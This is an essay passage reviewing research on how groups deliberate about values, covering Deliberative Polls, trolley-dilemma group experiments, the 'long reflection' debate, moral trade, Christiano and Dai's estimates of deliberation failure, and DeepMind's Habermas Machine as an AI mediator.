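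The control group can't show whether the briefing or the discussion changed participants' opinions, because its members received neither. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all, so the briefing alone probably doesn't cause most of the movement, though it could still shape the discussions that do. A better test would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, written by separate committees equally careful to be fair, and see whether the groups still moved in the same direction.

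Participants in America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll, became more favorable to immigration, but they also turned against some expensive progressive proposals. Among Democrats, support for a government savings bond for every newborn fell from 62 to 21 percent. If organizers were steering participants toward their own politics, we might instead expect Deliberative Polls to move opinion consistently to the left or right.

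Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, looked for a consistent direction of opinion change across many polls. Coders rated the values expressed in 65 survey statements on which participants had significantly changed their views. Whether support for a statement rose or fell had almost no relationship to how liberal or conservative it was (a correlation of 0.02). But participants tended to move toward cosmopolitan statements, those with a cross-border view of issues (0.21), and perhaps toward egalitarian ones (0.17). They also report a shift toward collectivist statements, but a correlation of 0.11 among only 65 statements could easily be due to chance.

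These relationships are weak, and the sample left out every statement on which opinion had stayed the same. But they are plausible, because a Deliberative Poll asks people to listen to everyone, treat one another as equals and think about the common good. Participants may carry these habits into their answers. If so, even a perfectly balanced briefing would not make the process neutral among values.

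The pattern was strongest for 25 statements about facts, such as whether free trade creates jobs. For those, the correlation was 0.43 with cosmopolitan views and 0.53 with collectivist ones. The 19 statements of personal opinion or value showed no clear pattern, but with so few statements the researchers could have detected only a large one.

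## What happens when groups discuss moral questions?

A few experiments study moral judgment directly by asking groups whether an action is right or wrong. Most use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one.

### Judging by outcomes and judging by rules

In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. People who judge by outcomes will usually approve of both actions, because one death is better than five. The best-known outcome-based theory is utilitarianism, which favors whatever does the most good for the greatest number. People who judge by rules, an approach philosophers call deontological, may think it wrong to kill an innocent person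 no matter how many others it would save. Psychologists therefore call it "utilitarian" to sacrifice one person and "deontological" to refuse, although people can give either answer for other reasons.

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, considered three ways discussion might affect moral judgments. First, group members might favor moral rules in public to look good, then return to their own opinions in private. Earlier research suggested that people trust those who stick to such rules. Second, discussion might make people more utilitarian by making them reason more carefully, in which case they should keep their new views afterward. Third, being in a group might ease the distress of approving a harmful act. Groups would then be more utilitarian than individuals, but only while their members were together.

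### A verdict that members did not keep

*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, a doctoral thesis (Keshmirian, 2021), describes the two experiments in full. In the first, 73 people in Munich privately rated 16 decisions from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Half the decisions came from sacrificial dilemmas and half from situations closer to ordinary life. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany but ignores it to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. The character always broke a rule for a greater benefit, so a higher rating counted as more utilitarian.

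The participants then met in groups of four or five, discussed eight of the decisions for up to three minutes each, and agreed on a rating for each one. Finally, everyone rated all 16 decisions again in private. The average private rating of the discussed decisions had been 3.99 beforehand, and the average group verdict was 4.25, a small but statistically clear difference. In the final round, however, people's ratings were no higher than at the start, and having discussed a decision made no difference.

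The second experiment, with 70 people on video calls, gave less clear results. The average was 3.87 alone, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 alone afterward. The final average was closer to the group average than to the first, but it was not statistically distinguishable from either. The evidence that members kept their original views therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

The temporary shift fits the idea that being with others eases distress, and participants in the second experiment did report less anxiety after the group stage than before it. But they reported the least anxiety after the final private ratings. If being calmer makes people more utilitarian, they should have been most utilitarian then, and they were not. Keshmirian does not explain this. The anxiety may also have faded because people had seen the dilemmas before. The experiment can't rule this out because nobody rated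 the dilemmas repeatedly without a discussion.

Whatever caused the shift, someone who saw only the groups' verdicts in the first experiment would have thought the members more utilitarian than they were. Keshmirian suggests that the verdicts may have been "a compromise rather than a genuine consensus". Such a compromise need not involve preference falsification in Kuran's sense, because a member can accept a joint rating of 5 to finish the task without fearing anyone's disapproval. But if a hospital's ethics committee reached its verdicts in this way, a later committee might mistake them for its predecessors' considered opinion, even though no member had held it. A private vote after the discussion would help prevent this mistake.

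Even when the average private rating stays the same, members' ratings may become more alike. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* found that members' private ratings of a dilemma moved closer together after discussion.

### Are groups really more utilitarian?

Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, also found a shift toward utilitarian answers in an earlier experiment with 221 participants and ten dilemmas. Groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian one. The same was true in Munich, so these groups stayed within what at least one member had thought acceptable. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, have since looked for a similar shift in groups of AI models.

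However, the Munich participants rated only the utilitarian option, so a group that became more tolerant of every option would have looked more utilitarian. *Compromising on Moral Issues*, a conference paper, reports two preregistered studies in which participants rated both options in each of ten dilemmas. Groups rated both the utilitarian and the deontological option as more acceptable and less obligatory than individuals had. We would expect this if members settled on a verdict that nobody strongly opposed. The group judgments also tended to polarize toward the majority's opinion and, unlike in the first Munich experiment, they changed members' later private judgments.

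A related problem with trolley cases is that a person who refuses to pull the lever may be following a rule against killing, or may dislike intervening in anything. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the CNI model, which separates these motives by using four versions of each dilemma. In two versions a moral norm forbids the action, and in the other two a norm requires it. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. The table shows what three people would do if each had only one motive.

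| Version | Cares only about consequences | Cares only about norms | Always prefers inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | Acts | Does not act | Does not act |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | Does not act | Does not act | Does not act |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | Acts | Acts | Does not act |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | Does not act | Acts | Does not act |

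The trolley problem belongs in the first row, where the person who follows norms and the person who avoids acting give the same answer. Their answers differ in the last two rows. Real people usually have a mixture of motives, and researchers can estimate how strongly each one affects them from the pattern of their answers across all four versions. Psychologists disagree about how well the model does this.

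*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used this approach to test whether groups are more utilitarian than individuals. Groups were more sensitive to consequences, but they cared just as much about norms and were no more willing to act. This result supports the claim that groups can be more utilitarian, but it counts against the stress explanation, which implies that groups find it easier to break a norm. Extra reflection may not explain the result either. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who consider their reasons give more weight to norms, but the groups gave norms no more weight than individuals did.

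### Groups that preferred to do nothing

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) put the lever version of the trolley problem to 119 women at a Japanese university. The students first had five seconds to answer, and 52.9 percent said they should pull the lever. When they answered again with no time limit, this fell to 43.7 percent. They then discussed the problem for about five minutes in groups of three or four, without having to reach a consensus, and each answered a third time. This time 37.0 percent favored pulling the lever.

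More than half of the decline came before the students had talked to each other. The further drop after the discussion was a net change of eight people. Every student went through the three stages in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without a discussion, so some of those eight might have changed their answers anyway.

The students' reasons are more informative. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person". Those who were more reluctant to take responsibility were less likely to pull the lever at every stage, whereas belief in deontological principles had no consistent effect. This reluctance was strong at the start and grew by the end. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore doubt that "deontological" is the right word for a refusal to pull the lever.

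*Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 84 Chinese adolescents aged 12 to 16 with 99 adults aged 18 to 26. Participants said what they would do in the lever and footbridge dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of three acquaintances who had to agree. To see whether the groups simply followed their majorities, we can calculate how many people would have been in groups that chose to act if the groups had formed at random and the majority had always won.

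| | Chose to act alone (%) | Expected under majority rule (%) | Chose to act in a group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, lever | 77 | 87 | 85 |
| Adults, lever | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 55 | 57 | 61 |
| Adults, footbridge | 24 | 15 | 3 |

The adolescents' group decisions are close to what majority rule would produce, but the adults' are not, at least in the footbridge dilemma. Twenty-four of the 99 adults were willing to push the man when they answered alone, but only one of the 33 groups chose to. If friends tend to think alike, majority rule would have produced even more groups willing to push than the table shows. In the lever dilemma, the adults' shift toward inaction was smaller and not statistically significant.

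The adult groups that chose not to act had moved toward the answer psychologists call deontological, but they seldom appealed to a moral rule. In the footbridge dilemma, their most common reason was that the five people on the track were to blame for their own danger, followed by the legal trouble that pushing someone would cause. Only six of the 46 coded reasons mentioned an equal right to life or a principle such as not harming others.

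Jiang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those in Munich because they asked people what they would do themselves, while the Munich participants judged someone else's decision. The Japanese students also had to imagine themselves at the lever. This is plausible, since approving of a journalist's silence does not make anyone responsible for it. But the studies also differed in country, age and choice of dilemmas, so we can't isolate the effect of the wording. Shared responsibility alone can't explain the difference either, since Keshmirian suggests that it may make a harmful act easier to approve, while Jiang and colleagues use it to help explain why adults avoided acting.

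### The person in the middle

More people have strong views about abortion than about trolley problems. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked two live crowds, one of 3,288 participants and one of 582, about abortion and other controversial subjects. Each person rated four actions from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and said how confident they were in each rating. Depending on the action, between 34 and 56 percent chose 0 or 10. Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a rating or record that they could not, and afterward everyone gave a revised individual rating.

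Groups that started further apart agreed less often, but the middle member's position also mattered. Groups whose ratings were more evenly spaced reached consensus more often, and the member with the middle rating had the most influence on the group's answer. This suggests that groups reach consensus through mediation rather than by following the majority. If they followed the majority, a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 should agree more easily than one that starts at 0, 5 and 10, because two of its members are already close. If they rely on mediation, the second group should agree more easily, because the person at 5 can talk to both sides.

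Groups also agreed more often when the middle member was confident and when the members on either side, especially the one most opposed to the action, were not. People near the middle of the scale were usually less confident than people at the ends, but 29 percent of those who chose 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more. The researchers call such people "confident grays".

Members of groups that reached consensus also changed their own ratings. The higher one extreme member's initial rating was, the higher the other's final rating tended to be. Groups that failed to agree showed no such relationship. This suggests that members did not agree merely to finish the task. However, the researchers did not control which groups included confident grays. Some groups may simply have had more open-minded members, who were readier both to agree and to change their minds.

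A confident person in the middle can help a group understand both sides, or offer it an easy way to stop arguing. Two people who settle on 5 may have found a principle they share, or they may have compromised between opposite ones. The middle member may also hold an extreme view. In a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10, the middle member is at 9 but the average is 6.3, so the group becomes more extreme if it follows that person. Overall, opinion became more extreme in 41.1 percent of the debates and less extreme in 42.5 percent. Moves toward the middle were somewhat larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for moves toward the extremes.

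### Like-minded groups and synchronized brains

The Law of Group Polarization suggests that groups should become more extreme mostly when their members start on the same side. Sobeh, Marcos Vakrat and Shamay‐Tsoory (2025), in *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, tested this with 188 people in Haifa, randomly assigned to groups of four. The participants rated ten trolley-style dilemmas from 1 to 8 in private, discussed each for up to 140 seconds, and rated it again in private. The researchers counted a group as like-minded on a dilemma if all four initial ratings were in the same half of the scale.

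Like-minded groups became more extreme by an average of 0.19 points, and mixed groups became less extreme by the same amount. The effect is small, but it appeared in private ratings after just over two minutes of discussion. Because the groups formed by chance, the result is hard to explain by the traits of people who seek out like-minded others.

In recordings of the discussions, participants argued for both sides in only 28 percent of the like-minded discussions, compared with 60 percent when one member disagreed with the other three and 75 percent when two members leaned each way. In the other 40 percent of the three-to-one discussions, the lone dissenter may have kept quiet. Some dissenters may also have had little to object to, since the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as on opposite sides.

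During the discussions, participants wore headsets that used infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The researchers measured synchrony, or how closely these levels rose and fell together among group members. In one region, part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports flexible thinking, greater synchrony was associated with a smaller difference in how far like-minded and mixed groups shifted toward the extremes. At average synchrony, like-minded groups shifted 0.39 points further than mixed ones. At two standard deviations above average, the difference was 0.05 points.

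Sobeh and colleagues propose that synchrony reflects a flexible state of mind that protects a group from extremism, though they caution that they have not shown causation. Their estimates also allow a less hopeful reading. In like-minded groups, the shift toward the extremes fell from 0.43 points at very low synchrony to 0.12 at very high synchrony. Mixed groups went from moderating by 0.30 points to becoming more extreme by 0.07, which accounts for more than half of the narrowing of the gap between the two kinds of group. The researchers also tested ten pairs of brain regions and found the effect in only one, so the result needs replication.

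### How much a trolley can tell us about values

These experiments give little reason to think that discussion generally favors either outcomes or rules. Groups moved toward utilitarian answers in Munich and away from them in China, and the reasons people gave often had little to do with either moral theory. The makeup of a group better predicts how its judgments will shift. In Haifa, like-minded groups polarized, as such groups often do on political questions, and mixed groups moderated. This is some evidence that findings about polarization also apply to moral judgments, at least to quick judgments about unfamiliar cases.

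It is less clear whether these findings carry over to values people have held for years. Someone can change their answer about pulling the lever without changing any value, for example by deciding that the workers should have stayed off the track. Nobody gains or loses anything by the answer, and there is evidence that answers to imaginary dilemmas predict real behavior weakly at best. A devout opponent of euthanasia might be much harder to move in three minutes than a student who has just heard of the trolley problem. But that person might also face much stronger pressure to stay silent among colleagues who disagree, which an experiment with strangers and trolleys would underestimate.

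The dilemmas also fix the alternatives in advance. A group can only pull the lever or leave it alone, with no third option like the lottery in Seattle, so we can't learn from these experiments whether discussion makes people forget alternatives or think of new ones.

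## When is agreement on values a success?

We can't judge whether an ethics committee was right to agree on an age rule until we decide what would make a value judgment correct. The answer affects how much of the research on crowds applies to values.

### Three standards for a value judgment

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If so, the jury theorem can apply to moral questions, but a large group helps only if its members are right more often than not. We can check this for weather forecasters by looking at their past forecasts. Nobody has a comparable record for moral judgments, and large majorities have supported slavery and religious persecution. A large majority on a moral question is therefore strong evidence only if we already have some reason to trust the voters on questions of that kind.

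According to a second view, idealized subjectivism, the right values for you are the ones you would hold after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts and no mistakes in reasoning. Other people's opinions can help you find these values to the extent that their ideal values resemble yours. Suppose people choosing between two options pick the one they would ideally favor 70 percent of the time. If someone's ideal choice matches yours in 80 percent of cases, their vote matches your ideal choice 62 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If your ideal choices match only half the time, their vote gives you no information about your ideal choice. It therefore seems better to consult people like yourself, but they probably share your blind spots.

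On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is morally better than another if and only if you prefer it, so a crowd has nothing to discover about values. A vote may settle a dispute fairly, but even a 90 percent majority is no evidence that the minority is mistaken. On all three views, however, crowds can correct the factual beliefs behind people's policy preferences.

### Different perspectives and different values

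The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who builds on Hong and Page's work in *Democratic Reason* (2013), thinks groups become smarter when their members see a problem in different ways and try different methods of solving it. She expects diversity of values or goals to get in the way. People often cite Hong and Page's simulation in favor of diversity in general, but all its solvers agree that a higher number is better. If half of them preferred lower numbers, they would undo the others' progress.

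If a nurse, a statistician and a former patient on a hospital committee all want to save as many years of life as possible, they can correct one another's ideas about what a rule would do. A fourth member might think that everyone should have an equal chance of treatment, however many years they would gain. Her dissent may show the others that they have been pursuing the wrong goal, though it won't help them save more years. Hong and Page's model can't represent that discovery because the solvers' goal never changes.

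The classic argument for hearing people with different values is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that those who suppress it assume they cannot be mistaken. More often, he thought, each side has part of the truth and needs the other for the rest. Even if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. In time they may forget what it means and stop living by it.

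Mill's first two arguments assume that opinions can be true or false, so they are strongest if moral realism is correct. The others make only the weaker assumption that people should understand what they value. Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and will defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers. This seldom happens in a like-minded group.

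Mill expected more questions to be settled as humanity improved. He welcomed this, though he regretted losing the opponents who keep people alert to the reasons for their beliefs. He thought we may rely on a belief if the whole world has a standing invitation to prove it wrong and nobody has done so. But people may not take up the invitation if they fear disapproval or grew up without hearing the objection, so an unchallenged value may have survived very little criticism.

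### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

A group can make progress without agreeing on an answer if its members come to agree on what the question is. Suppose three committee members rank three policies for allocating organs: strict priority for younger patients, mild priority for them, and no priority.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | Strict | Mild | None |
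| Ivo | Mild | None | Strict |
| Jun | None | Strict | Mild |

Hana and Jun prefer strict priority to mild, Hana and Ivo prefer mild to none, and Ivo and Jun prefer none to strict. Whatever the committee chooses, two of its three members would rather have one of the other policies. Jun ranks mild priority last because he wants a clear rule, and a mild preference for the young would be hard to apply consistently. Suppose the discussion convinces him that the real issue is how much age should count. No priority remains his first choice, but mild priority becomes his second. Mild priority then beats each alternative by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their first choice.

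Political scientists call the new rankings single-peaked, which means that the options lie along one line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether Deliberative Polls bring people closer to this pattern by measuring the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. In the example, this share rises from two-thirds to 100 percent.

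It rose in the polls too, especially on less prominent issues and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the answers did not generally increase, so people were not simply adopting the same opinion.

Agreeing on the question is a more realistic aim than unanimity, and it makes a majority's choice more meaningful. But a group can agree on the question too soon. Jun was right that a vague rule is hard to apply, yet the committee's new way of seeing the dispute leaves out both his concern and the option of a lottery.

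### The long reflection

A committee can reopen most of its decisions, but the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are concerned with choices that humanity might never be able to undo, such as how to settle other star systems. They have promoted what they call the "long reflection". MacAskill, writing for the research organization Forethought, describes it as a stable state of the world in which we are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be.

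In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes this period of reflection the second of three phases, according to *What is existential security*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level and keep it there, then reflect, and only afterward try to achieve its potential. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths for the middle phase, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

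The purpose of protecting against narrow values is to avoid value lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could let people in power preserve their values indefinitely, because software doesn't age and can copy itself exactly. He wants humanity to make as much moral progress as it can before any lock-in. He accepts that this involves a "lock-in paradox", since society would have to make some institutions and ideas permanent to keep worse values from taking over.

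The economist Robin Hanson objects to this part of the plan in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He argues that any central power strong enough to promote a long reflection and limit competition between nations would also be strong enough to freeze its own values. Hanson expects competition to produce some convergence eventually, but thinks convergence would happen much faster under such a power. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past.

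Hanson is right that the guardian of an open debate could end it. But MacAskill points out that if values are left to competition, the ideologies that win may be those best at building armies and suppressing rivals. One answer is to restrict only irreversible acts and leave people free to argue, migrate and experiment. This would need less power than supervising the whole debate, though someone would still have to enforce the restrictions. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim, "viatopia", a state from which humanity could reach excellent futures even if it doesn't yet know which it wants. In a passage quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, he suggests that many moral points of view would flourish there.

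A critic who writes as Larks worries that if the long reflection restricted economic growth and space settlement, people would lose contact with the practical problems that reward clear thinking. Moral philosophers may lose nothing by holding false beliefs, unlike a company that loses money when it is wrong about its customers. Moral ideas could then spread because they are enjoyable or bring status. Without growth, people could also gain resources only at one another's expense, which would give them a motive to invent moral arguments for deserving more. Larks would prefer to reflect while the economy grows and humanity spreads through space.

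As Larks acknowledges, it is unclear whether the long reflection would restrict growth at all. MacAskill's version includes political experiments and fairly free migration, which would give people some practical evidence about how different societies work. Larks replies that MacAskill's suggested limits on the population of powerful countries might prevent people from moving to them. The objection is a good reason not to separate moral debate from the rest of life, but a weaker reason to settle space during the reflection, which is supposed to inform that choice.

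### Would reflection lead people to the same values?

Even a safe and open debate lasting thousands of years might not end in agreement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, rough agreement would not be enough, because people with similar moral views might still regard each other's ideal future as mostly a waste.

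People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. For example, someone who wants to maximize people's pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy their preferences both favor curing diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly have preferences at all.

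Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church officially gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Liberal values may likewise have spread more because liberal countries became rich and won wars than because the arguments for them were better. In addition, the victims of past injustices could often campaign for themselves, which animals and people who do not yet exist cannot do.

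MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but they worry that people might not be motivated to learn or follow the correct morality, which might strike most of them as alien. On one theory, believing that something is right necessarily gives a person some motivation to do it, so people might avoid learning moral truths that would demand too much of them. On another, people could accept those truths and remain unmoved, as when someone agrees that they ought to give more to charity but doesn't.

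If the standard is instead what each person would value after ideal reflection, there is little reason to expect people to converge on the same values. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust intuitions that conflict with a simple theory. On the simplest form of subjectivism, accurate convergence would require everyone else to come to share your present preferences, which is very unlikely.

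MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a random walk. If two people start with the same view and each changes it by random steps, more reflection would produce more disagreement, because the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps. On a single scale with steps of one unit, they will typically be about 14 units apart after 100 steps each and 28 after 400.

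A pull toward the truth would change this. If each person also moved a tenth of the way back toward the right answer at every step, the typical distance would level off at about three units, however long they continued. But a pull toward a catchy, mistaken idea would keep them together just as well. If people converge after long reflection, something is attracting them, but we would need other evidence to tell whether it is good reasons.

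The argument that near agreement is not enough depends heavily on assuming that the target is narrow. That assumption may hold for a decision about how to use whole galaxies, but a hospital committee can find a good policy without settling which experiences are best. People who fail to converge on the best possible future can still reach a great deal of useful moral agreement.

### When compromise can replace agreement

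MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care less about. In an example from EA Forum's *Moral trade*, Greg cares more about animals and Paul more about poverty. If Paul becomes a vegetarian and Greg starts donating to the poor, both think the world has improved, although neither has persuaded the other. Greg and Paul know what they have agreed to and why, unlike the Munich groups whose verdicts could pass for their members' real opinions.

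Trade works best when one policy can largely satisfy both sides. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls half of a society's resources. If they act separately, each gets half of what it could achieve with all the resources. If together they can create a society that achieves 80 percent of what each wants, both gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two groups who want to worship different gods may have less to trade, despite having more similar values, because no act of worship would satisfy both. Trade is also difficult when every group wants to devote as many resources as possible to its own very specific purpose.

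Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose people carrying out such threats use 1 percent of all resources to do as much harm as possible. If harms and benefits count equally, this lowers the value of the future from 100 percent of its potential to 98 percent. If a harm counts 100 times as much as a benefit, the value falls below zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the problem important but have not studied it in depth.

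Compromise can help only if some people still hold the right values and have something to bargain with. This makes concentrated power dangerous even if the rulers mean well. If one person in 1,000 holds the correct view, a random group of ten rulers has only a 1 percent chance of including anyone who does, compared with 63 percent for a group of 1,000. A majority can also shut out a minority by banning what the minority wants. A group that hopes for unanimity sees minority views as disagreements left to resolve, but if it may need to compromise, premature consensus can leave no one who holds those views to bargain with.

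### How likely is deliberation to go wrong?

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests a way for people to reflect without first stopping competition. AI systems would earn money, compete and protect people while those people decided what they wanted. People would then direct how the AI systems used the influence they had gained. This avoids the need for a power that can halt all competition, which was Hanson's concern, but it requires AI systems that reliably act for the people they represent. Christiano also doubts that anyone can fully separate deliberation from competition, because people who reason together also have motives to manipulate one another.

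In the comments, Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for years, asked what fraction of the future's potential value humanity would lose because people fail to deliberate correctly. Dai's answer was "easily >50%". Christiano guessed that humanity would lose 10 percent to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent to "hard" ones. These figures are expected losses rather than probabilities that deliberation will fail, so a loss of 20 percent could mean a one-in-five chance of losing everything or the certain loss of a fifth.

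Christiano thought competition might halve the easy losses, because groups that reason badly tend to lose influence, but would do little to reduce most of the hard ones. That would lower the total from 20 to about 15 percent. He thought most of the easy losses would come from people locking in a poor view rather than from ordinary mistakes in debate, so he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible.

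Dai was more pessimistic about what happens without competition. He argued that good habits of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because other societies were conquered or wanted to keep up. Without such pressure, these habits might drift like fashions in clothing, since people also use their beliefs to signal who they are. Christiano replied that there was little evidence for widespread and permanent backsliding. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence that backsliding would be permanent, but pointed to a recent decline in political discussion and asked what would make people "snap out of it".

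Both estimates are guesses, and we can't tell from research on groups which is closer. That research gives some support to Dai's question, because mistaken values seldom meet the kind of outside evidence that can break a cascade of false beliefs about a drug. But if Christiano is right that lock-in causes most of the avoidable loss, people can reduce that loss by keeping their options open, even if they never learn to deliberate very well.

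Dai later added that we might want to arrange collective debates so that the better arguments win, but people disagree about which arguments are better. He thinks resolving that disagreement would take a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. If so, a group can't check directly whether the best argument won and has to rely on less direct signs.

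### Testing a consensus

Agreement is stronger evidence of good reasoning when separate groups reach it from different starting points. Suppose two groups start on opposite sides. They might agree 60 percent of the time if they weigh the reasons well, and 10 percent of the time if talking only strengthens their first leanings. Agreement would then make the odds that they reasoned well six times higher. If both groups had started on the same side, the figures might be 80 and 95 percent, and agreement would slightly lower those odds.

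The groups also need separate sources of information. Republicans and Democrats in America in One Room often moved the same way, but they had read the same briefing. The result is harder to interpret when groups end up far apart. If there is one moral truth, they can't all be right, but if the right values depend on the person, they may have reasoned equally well.

Members should also agree when they answer in private, preferably some time after the discussion. The groups in the first Munich experiment would fail this test, because their members returned to roughly their original ratings. That isn't necessarily a problem if the group presents its decision as a compromise. Passing the test is weaker evidence if long silence may have turned pretended preferences into sincere ones, as Kuran warned.

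We can also ask whether dissenters can state the losing case. Seattle's committee considered a lottery at its first meeting and then dropped it. Suppose someone had asked the members several years later why they did not draw lots. If one member could give the best argument for a lottery and the others could explain why they still rejected it, the choice would look considered. If nobody could remember why anyone had wanted a lottery, the committee would have lost an alternative, perhaps without refuting it. The majority's summary of the losing case is not enough, for the reason Mill gave, so people who believe that case should say whether the summary is fair.

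A group should demand more of its consensus when it can't reverse the decision. Suppose its members are 90 percent likely to be right, and a review in ten years would catch half of their mistakes. If they can change a policy later, they can adopt it now and still hold the review, which leaves a 5 percent chance of a lasting mistake. If the choice is permanent, acting now leaves a 10 percent chance. Waiting has drawbacks too, but Christiano guesses that each year of delay in settling space would lose only about a billionth of the value at stake. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would lose 0.001 percent.

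A legal right to reverse a decision only helps if someone remembers the alternative, wants it and is free to propose it. AI systems that learn from present opinion could make such people rarer. Reversing a decision also can't always undo its effects. A hospital can abandon an age rule next year, but it can't give back the years that patients lost because of it.

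## Can AI mediators help people agree without flattening their views?

A hospital committee that can't agree on an age rule could ask an AI mediator to gather its members' views and draft statements they might share. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public reasoning. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. A statement that all the members approve may record what they have in common, or its wording may let each of them read their own opinion into it.

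### A simulated election

People who use the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. Each group member privately writes a short opinion. A language model then drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines these predicted rankings as if they were real votes. The members then rank the top drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner. Each member privately writes a criticism of the winner, and the system drafts and selects again using these criticisms. The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism, and the whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

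Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla want younger patients to have priority for scarce organs, and they join a committee with Lena and Marco, who oppose this. The system has three drafts and predicts these rankings.

| Draft | Ana and Ben | Carla | Lena and Marco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients go first | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Age decides only between equally sick patients | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Age plays no part | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

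The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the drafts two at a time. Carla, Lena and Marco prefer the middle draft to the first, and Ana, Ben and Carla prefer it to the third, so it wins both comparisons by three votes to two. That makes it the overall winner, although only Carla ranks it first. Lena might then object that it ignores patients who have waited for years, and a revised draft could consider waiting time before age.

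But if Carla had the same ranking as Ana and Ben, "Younger patients go first" would beat both of the other drafts three to two. Equal votes don't protect a minority from a united majority. The minority's influence then depends on whether the first model writes a draft that some of the majority prefer to their own position, and on whether the majority responds to the minority's criticisms.

### What the experiments found

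To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. The experiment did not include professional mediators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

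The criticisms seem to have helped. In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. They also preferred statements from a machine that had been given their criticisms to statements from one that had not, so the result was not simply due to the extra time they had spent.

Members' own opinions moved closer together too. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent.

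In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's written opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. This suggests that the group statements did more than expose people to other views. But these participants could not answer one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine produces more agreement than an ordinary conversation or a Deliberative Poll. The AI may not be essential, because an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged similarly when participants had preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's.

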